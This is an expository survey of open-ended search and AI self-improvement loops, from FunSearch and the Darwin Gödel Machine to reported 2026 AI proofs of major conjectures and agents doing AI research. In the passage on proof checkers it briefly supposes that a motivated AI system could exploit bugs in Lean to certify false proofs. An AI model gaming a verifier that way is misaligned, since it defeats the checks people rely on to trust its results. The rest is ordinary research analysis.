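A system could produce an unlimited number of new things, most of them worthless. In novelty search, the designer decides what counts as new by choosing the descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the exploration and its results depend on the designer's beliefs. But without such restrictions, the search can fail to make progress, as it did in the maze without outer walls. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search is ineffective in unrestricted domains, and reintroduces human choices.

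In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the observer chooses what matters by choosing how to measure error. A research student reading a series of papers, for example, would try to predict their methods but not their fonts. Requiring learnability rules out pure noise but not trivia. A robot could learn to carry a red block to a corner, then a blue block, then two blue blocks, and each task would be new and easy to learn. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might similarly spend its effort on obscure theorems. They regard directing such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

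OMNI, a 2023 method, uses a language model to choose tasks that people would find interesting. This approach is plausible because the model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, which reflects what people care about. It would probably rate another coloured block as uninteresting. However, the method makes exploration depend on past data again. Like any learned evaluator, the model may rate unfamiliar ideas wrongly, including those whose value nobody has yet recognised.

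This kind of mistake is also hard to notice. A later experiment may expose a bad proposal that a judge accepted, but nobody runs the experiment when a model rates a good idea as uninteresting. A designer could reserve part of the budget for tasks that the model rates as uninteresting, which would waste some effort but show how often those ratings are wrong.

### Can a fixed system keep producing novelty?

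Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that no choice of tasks would be enough, because a fixed, closed system can't be open-ended. Their theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

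The theorem assumes a system with a finite description, a fixed computable rule for getting from each state to the next, a fixed starting state and no later input. Let Hₙ be the record of all the languages and axioms in which the system has reasoned up to round n. Running the system again from its starting state reproduces this record, so

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(system) + 2 log₂ n + constant.

The theorem's other assumption is persistent novelty. In every round, the system must add information that no short program could compute from the earlier record, so that K(Hₙ) grows by at least c bits each time and is at least K(H₀) + cn after n rounds. This lower limit grows in proportion to n, while the upper limit grows only with the logarithm of n, so the lower limit must eventually exceed the upper one. If the system's description takes a billion bits and each round adds ten, that happens within about 100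 million rounds. Hegelich and colleagues show that the system need not add novelty in every round, as long as the total keeps outgrowing 2 log₂ n.

The proof is valid, but the kind of novelty it measures is a poor guide to discovery. Each coin toss adds one bit, whereas the proof of a conjecture already in the record adds almost nothing, because a short program that tries all possible proofs will eventually find it. AlphaGo's strategies also contain little new information by this measure, because they follow from a fixed training program, the rules of Go and a pseudorandom number generator, yet they surprised and taught expert players. Zenil's argument from the data-processing inequality has the same weakness.

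Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program can generate endless apparent complexity. They conclude that at least one of four things must change over time: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the outside information available to it. But their proof implies that only a change in outside information is enough, because a program that rewrites its language and rules by a fixed procedure is still computable from its starting state.

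They recognise that a group of such agents, connected only to one another, is also a single fixed system, so they add an external memory of unlimited size. This keeps the group from running out of states and repeating itself, but it would not remove the limit on complexity if the agents filled the memory by fixed rules alone.

Most proposed self-improvement loops receive outside information, so the same reasoning gives a weaker limit for them. Apart from the small logarithmic term, the record can't contain more incompressible information than the system started with plus what it has since received.

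## Program search guided by language models

A self-improvement loop can get outside information easily when a computer can run each candidate and score the result. Program search does this with a population of programs. In each round, it copies one or more of the better programs into a prompt, a language model writes a changed version, and an evaluator runs and scores it. The search discards programs that crash or break the rules and adds good, varied ones to the population. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

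The model's weights usually stay fixed, so progress accumulates in the population of programs. The search can reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt, just as feedback after each step makes a long sequence of correct choices easier to find. This depends on the score rising at each step, though a varied population helps when it doesn't.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and applied it to the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the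 largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers supplied a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model rewrote only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that treated all points alike. Each prompt contained two earlier versions in order of score, and the model wrote a third. The system evolved several groups of programs, called islands, separately. Every four hours it cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a top program from a surviving island. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, so it would take about 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success.

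People could read the programs and learn from them. In a related search for sets used to build very large cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric sets. That program had raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

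A short program can also work on problems far outside the range of sizes the search tested it on. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a different rule on small problems. On test problems of the same size, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the largest problems in the same collection, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the evolved rule's advantage grew with size.

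### AlphaEvolve

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in 2025. It can change whole programs, whereas FunSearch changed a single function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps its population of programs varied with islands or MAP-Elites, the grid-based archive.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. When this method is applied repeatedly to n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.793, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. The gain is small, but people had been working on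 the problem for decades.

AlphaEvolve also improved the computing behind Gemini, the family of models that proposes its changes. It sped up one of the low-level routines used in training by 23% on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Those figures imply that the routine took roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. A new rule for scheduling jobs recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design among the system's other uses. These improvements are steps in a self-improvement loop, since the system reduced the time needed to train its successors, but a 1% reduction hardly speeds up the next round.

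### What the model, the population and the evaluator contribute

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of FunSearch with parts removed. Each version had five runs to find a set of 3,003 vectors. The full system succeeded twice, and a version that showed the model one earlier program instead of two succeeded once. The versions without islands, without evolution or without a skeleton never succeeded. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one or none, but removing parts also reduced the average size of the sets found, most of all without the skeleton or without evolution.

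StarCoder, a weaker open model, never completed the set either, but it found sets large enough to beat the earlier record for the growth rate of cap sets. Random changes to the code did much worse, even though the researchers had tuned them by hand. After more than 50 million programs, they were still at least 240 vectors short. The language model is therefore useful mainly because it proposes sensible changes, and it doesn't have to be the best model available. All of these tests kept the evaluator, because without it there would be no way to choose which programs to keep.

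Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results got worse without evolution, without detailed context in the prompt, or with only a small model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The system also beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems with the same budgets, so the design of the search matters as well as the model.

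### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to the code of the agent that writes the changes, while the underlying language model stays fixed. It started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and overwrite whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system scores the result on a coding benchmark. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, as about half of them could.

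An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. A childless agent that solves only 30% gets 0.12, so the search will often try it first.

The table shows scores after 80 rounds on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

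| Version | SWE-bench, % | Polyglot, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On SWE-bench, the search gained 19 of the 30 points even when the starting agent made every modification, so those points did not require the agents to get better at modifying agents. Much of the archive's value came from allowing the search to return to an earlier agent after a bad change. Always returning to the best agent raised the score from 23.0% to 39.7%, and also exploring weaker agents raised it to 50.0%. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

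These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't hold spending constant. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so at least the full system's result on that benchmark is repeatable. The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%. Some drop is normal after choosing the best of many candidates on a small test.

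The improvements transferred unevenly to other models. The system evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point over the starting agent with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues describe both results as general improvements, but the Polyglot result hardly supports that. Most of the changes were ones a software engineer might have suggested, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose among them.

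*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the step that turns test results into a suggested improvement specifically for coding, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit all of itself. The part that makes changes uses the earlier agents and their scores to choose what to change.

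Besides coding, the experiments had agents predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, agents practised on making the robot walk forward and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
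| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gains because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents and the hand-customised system did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the safest conclusion is that hyperagents did about as well without the customisation. On Polyglot, they also improved about as much as the original system.

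Another experiment tested whether a learned improvement procedure works in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers froze the procedures that had evolved on paper-review and robotics tasks and used each one to produce new graders for 50 rounds. The median score rose from 0 to 0.630, while the original procedure produced no improvement. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 from transferring only the task-solving part. The evolved programs had added a record of past scores and a lasting memory. One memory entry recorded that a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and included a plan to correct this.

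This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve agents in a way that carries over to another field, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. The graders again started at zero because of their output format, so part of the improvement was learning to answer in the right form. When the system could keep editing its improvement procedure for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 from the transferred programs and 0.610 from scratch, which are not significantly different. Starting from the transferred programs saved time but may not have raised the final score. In the main experiments, people also fixed the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents.

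### When the reachable changes run out

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a simple condition under which such loops must slow down. Suppose the quality of a system starts at V₀ and can never exceed B, and round t raises it by an expected ηₜ > 0. The gains can't add up to more than the room available, so

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀,

and ηₜ must tend to zero. If an agent starts at 0.4 and its present tools can take it no further than 0.6, at most 20 rounds can gain 0.01 or more.

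The ceiling B depends on which changes the agent can reach. In an example from the paper, a coding agent writes and keeps a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check patches that it couldn't check before. If that raises the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.8, the gains can grow again, although nobody has retrained the model. The argument assumes that changes to the harness can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, and that the fixed weights impose a final ceiling on every harness. If gains never fell below a fixed amount, the ceiling would have to rise forever, which is impossible on a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks solved.

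The theorem is almost self-evident, and it does not specify how high the ceiling is or how long it takes to approach it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also had models revise their solutions to 55 software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But tasks that were already solved counted as zero gain, so the average would have fallen even without a ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also shrank from one commit to the next, but the same happened in sessions from before AI tools existed.

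A better test would hold the model fixed and add tools one at a time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose such an experiment but don't run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence, since its score rose from 20% to 50% with a fixed model. However, better tools might only have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Comparing pass@k before and after would help to show whether it also became able to solve new ones.

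*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added knowledge instead of tools. Its agents practised in unfamiliar software and saved notes. With these notes, fixed models fully completed about 35 of 82 computer tasks, up from 31. The agents could see the target tasks when they chose what to practise, so this is weak evidence of a general gain.

### When too much becomes reachable

Giving an agent more ways to change itself can make it harder for the agent to learn from a limited number of examples. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) combine all the rules an agent could reach through its own changes into one class. They prove that enough examples can guarantee near-optimal performance for every data distribution if and only if this class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label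 in every possible way.

In their example, an agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign once, so it can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus. At degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1. Suppose the agent raises the degree whenever doing so improves its chosen measure of success. With m different points, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence of accuracy on new points. The generalisation guarantee still holds if the degree has a fixed cap.

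The theorem assumes independent examples from one unchanging distribution, bounded losses, and changes to one aspect of the agent at a time. The combined class also matters, because infinitely many single-rule classes, each with a VC dimension of zero, can together contain every possible labelling.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the new rule belongs to a family of limited capacity that the designer chose in advance, and its error on separate validation data is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old rule's. ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any rule in that family. Validation error could be ε too low for the new rule and ε too high for the old one, so the true error still falls by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, can't go below 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

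Real agents easily meet the condition, but meeting it guarantees little in practice. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, so their VC dimension is at most about L. For a megabyte of code, this bound is 8 million, while the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated its best agents on at most 200 tasks. Such an agent may still do well on new tasks, because the theorem covers the worst possible distribution and most real problems are easier. But a loop that changes its own tasks violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, so even a small VC dimension wouldn't guarantee success on the new tasks. The two theorems are compatible if designers let the set of reachable programs grow only as they collect more evidence to choose among them.

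### Problems without a cheap score

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch worked best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program skeleton with one part to evolve. For example, if the task is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, each extra condition satisfied raises the score. The researchers placed theorem proving outside the method's scope because a half-finished proof has no obvious score of this kind.

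Writing the evaluator can also be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing early results. In these cases people, rather than the search, worked out what counted as a good program.

Slow evaluation is a separate obstacle. FunSearch needed about two million programs to find its set of 3,003 vectors. If each evaluation took 12 hours of training, testing that many would take one machine about 2,700 years. Testing the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents would take 40 days. When tests are slow, the system has to propose fewer bad candidates and choose carefully which ones to develop.

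*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model on 5,758 machine-learning engineering tasks, in which an agent builds a predictive model from a data set and may wait minutes or hours for a result. The model learns to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two programs. The search that uses the model selects which program to develop next based on quality, recent progress and novelty, so it doesn't always select the best program so far.

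Training raised the average medal rate on a set of past data-science competitions from 39.4% to 60.6%, with the same search method and 12 hours per task. A stronger search that also used general lessons from earlier work raised it to 71.2%. On a separate scientific benchmark, the trained model matched the best published result on 70% of tasks, compared with 50% for the untrained one. The model had therefore learned something about which changes improve results, and this knowledge carried over to other tasks.

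Program search guided by a language model usually tests candidates in experiments that finish within hours. A new pretraining method may show its benefit only in a full-size training run, which even a large company can rarely afford to repeat. Researchers therefore usually rely on small experiments and assume that the method that is better at small scale is also better at large scale. If a small experiment ranks two methods wrongly, the search drops the better one, and researchers may not notice the mistake.

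## New discoveries and automated AI research

Mathematics largely avoids the problem of slow and misleading experiments, because a computer can check a finished formal proof completely. In late 2026, AI systems used this advantage to settle several famous open problems. No training set contained the answers, but the training sets did contain most of the earlier mathematics that the answers draw on, so it is unclear how far the systems went beyond what they had learned.

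### Three results from late 2026

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of n! products, each containing one entry from every row and every column. In the determinant, half the products have a minus sign, while in the permanent none do. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. A 30 × 30 determinant takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations, while the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion for n = 30.

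In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a class that contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. The conjecture therefore means that the permanent cannot be computed that efficiently. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports that in more than forty years nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent better than about n² log n operations.

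On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude's proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. Claude proved that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. Because n = 2^(log n), this equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. But the exponent grows very slowly; if c is 1, it reaches 10 only when n is 2^1000.

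The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the new step in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Claude adapted Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, an existing theory for comparing the difficulty of large algebraic problems, to split the argument into two cases. The proof uses a rank argument for one case and diagonalisation for the other. Diagonalisation builds an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains all the real numbers. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) calls diagonalisation the oldest trick in the book. He adds that neither company's proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that targeted a closely related question.

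The proof therefore relies on tools that mathematicians already had but had not managed to make work on this problem. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the proof goes far beyond earlier techniques.

The new step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to describe. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. This implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. Earlier in the autumn, an AI system had proved that the real parts of these zeros lie between 1/8 and 7/8. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that result already had most of the consequences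 for number theory.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. He had worked with Claude to produce 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians then confirmed every step with several different checking programs.

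Experts can't yet explain why the proof works. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's short outline makes no sense to specialists, one of whom takes the result seriously only because of the Lean code. Unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can achieve together, but nobody can say how original its ideas are until people understand them.

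The answer to the invariant subspace problem is much shorter. Every complex matrix maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has well-defined lengths and angles. Must every linear operator that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself? In the 1980s, mathematicians found operators with no such subspace in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, but the Hilbert-space question stayed open.

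In December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper in which Claude constructs an operator on a Hilbert space with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The Banach space version was already settled, so a formal proof about the wrong kind of space would not have resolved the open question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, and the proof passed three separate checkers.

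These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they received, so they must have tried more than 3,700. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others.

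Some apparent discoveries were also not new. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. The models may have reproduced those answers from their training data or found them independently. An earlier solution is much less likely to have gone unnoticed for a problem as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis.

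### Recombination or something more?

The models may only be recombining known methods faster and more widely than people can, or they may also be producing methods that go beyond anything in their training data. The results are consistent with both readings. *OMEGA* draws a similar distinction between compositional and transformative generalisation.

The solution to Erdős problem 1196 is a clear case of recombination. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, solved the problem with ChatGPT, using a strategy that Nature reports surprised specialists. Tao explains in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Tao and the mathematician Jared Lichtman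 already see other uses for the idea, so recombining known methods can lead to new mathematics beyond the problem being solved.

Other results also depend on recent human work. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes this work, which ran in parallel with OpenAI's solution.

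The best evidence for the second reading comes from experts who found ideas in AI proofs unfamiliar. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving it for much of her career, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. According to her husband (Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*), she reported that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two codes that researchers normally use for such proofs. She also found the paper almost unreadable and thought that a more natural proof might exist. James Maynard of Oxford said of an earlier Claude result about prime numbers that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one (*Scientific American*, "No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math"). These first impressions could change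 as people trace the ideas back through the literature.

A different kind of evidence is the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed was true. The hypothesis, from 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical conditions on n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero. Researchers derived many other results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive multiple of n, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

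A model that only repeated the literature would have treated the hypothesis as probably true. The refutation is therefore good evidence against simple imitation, but the model could still have produced a surprising algorithm by recombining familiar parts. Two researchers soon wrote simpler versions of the proof, which suggests that people could follow the main idea with the tools they already had.

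The dispute depends partly on how large the recombined parts are. Every formal proof applies a fixed set of logical rules, so at that level all mathematics is recombination, including Cantor's. Whether a proof goes beyond recombination can be usefully answered only relative to a stated library of methods, such as everything published by a certain date. Researchers could then check how many of the proof's lemmas and definitions are already in the library, how long it takes to state the rest, and whether later proofs reuse the new parts. A definition that later work in several fields relies on would be much better evidence of a new method than a construction used in only one proof.

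Barrier theorems offer a sharper test, because they prove that a whole class of methods cannot solve a given problem. The natural proofs barrier, for example, rules out a broad class of arguments about the difficulty of computation, provided that strong enough cryptography exists. A solution to a problem behind such a barrier must use a method outside that class, but the method doesn't have to be new. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation, which is more than a century old, allows the VP ≠ VNP proofs to avoid the natural proofs barrier.

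The largest remaining problem of this type is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow argues in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are no good approaches to build on. A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he doesn't expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime. If he is right that there are no good approaches to build on, a proof by an AI would be strong evidence for the second reading.

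Experts have recently been poor at predicting what AI can prove. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that as recently as 2022 he had not imagined models finding proofs themselves. AlphaEvolve had already found a small improvement in matrix multiplication when, in October 2026, OpenAI reduced the exponent for large matrices from about 2.371 to 2.25. Gasarch thought that someone might lower it further or that progress might stop, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. OpenAI did so in November, as he recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). So an expert's belief that a problem needs new ideas is only moderate evidence that its solution contains them.

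### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material needed for general relativity existed by 1911. Special relativity was six years old, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein had also noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. But nobody had combined these ideas and observations into a theory in which matter curves space and time.

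The test would have an unusually good way of scoring answers. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, whereas general relativity gives about 1.75. A model that reproduced 0.83 would only have matched its training data, but one whose equations gave 1.75, and also Mercury's 43 arcseconds without any adjustment, would have gone well beyond that data.

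Even a success would not settle whether the model had only recombined existing ideas, because it would have learned the geometry from its training data. But it would show that a model can make a conceptual change of the kind people regard as most original, and that matters more for self-improvement than whether the change is called recombination. A failure would be less informative. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the model might be too weak. The experimenters also know the answer, and a prompt that suggested treating gravity as geometry would give away much of the discovery.

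Existing models of this kind are much too small for the full test. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They tested it on Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991. After seeing example programs, it solved a few very simple problems. For example, given a function that encodes messages by shifting letters, it wrote the decoder by changing an addition into a subtraction. The model learned from context about something absent from its training data, but it went only slightly beyond the examples. Levine and colleagues also found that some later text had slipped into their data, which could easily ruin a test about relativity.

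### What mathematics offers that AI research lacks

In mathematics, a proof checker reliably tests every finished proof that a search produces, usually with little computation. Aaronson noted in November 2026 that nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while companies had withdrawn several results that lacked one. He also warned that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI system could probably exploit such flaws.

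The checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A person has to compare the formal statement with the claim, although reading a statement takes far less work than reading millions of lines of proof.

Most questions in AI research have no such check. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 51%. The old and new models would each have to answer about 20,000 independent test questions before the difference was twice its standard error. That number accounts only for noise in the test. Retraining the same model with a different random seed may change the score by as much as the new method did, so the researchers also have to repeat the training.

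Open problems in mathematics also come with a precise question that is already considered worth answering. People had decided long before 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, for example, whereas an AI research system has to find its own questions.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford tested whether a language model could propose good research questions. They asked 49 researchers to write ideas on seven topics in language processing, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their source, and 79 researchers reviewed them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

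The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

In 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested such ideas by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. After the experiments, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

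The comparison is convincing because it uses the same ideas before and after they were carried out. A reader of a proposal has to guess whether it will work, and it is easier to be optimistic about an unfamiliar one. A self-improvement loop that selected proposals by their early novelty scores would have favoured the AI ideas, and the mistake would have become visible only after thousands of hours of work. Human reviewers can misjudge proposals in this way as well as models. The study covers a model from 2024 and 43 projects in one field, so it probably understates what current systems can propose.

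### How much AI research can agents do?

Agents already do a growing share of the work needed to carry out a research idea. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents had completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

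Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved, because a failed attempt also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task anyway. At a success rate of 23%, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, which saves 6%. At 46%, it is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. At 79%, it is 1.1 hours, a saving of 62%. These figures assume that the person notices every failure. Any that go unnoticed will set back later work.

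OpenAI's figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to complete. The figures understate progress if researchers began delegating harder tasks between March and October, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem but might stop resembling the researchers' actual work.

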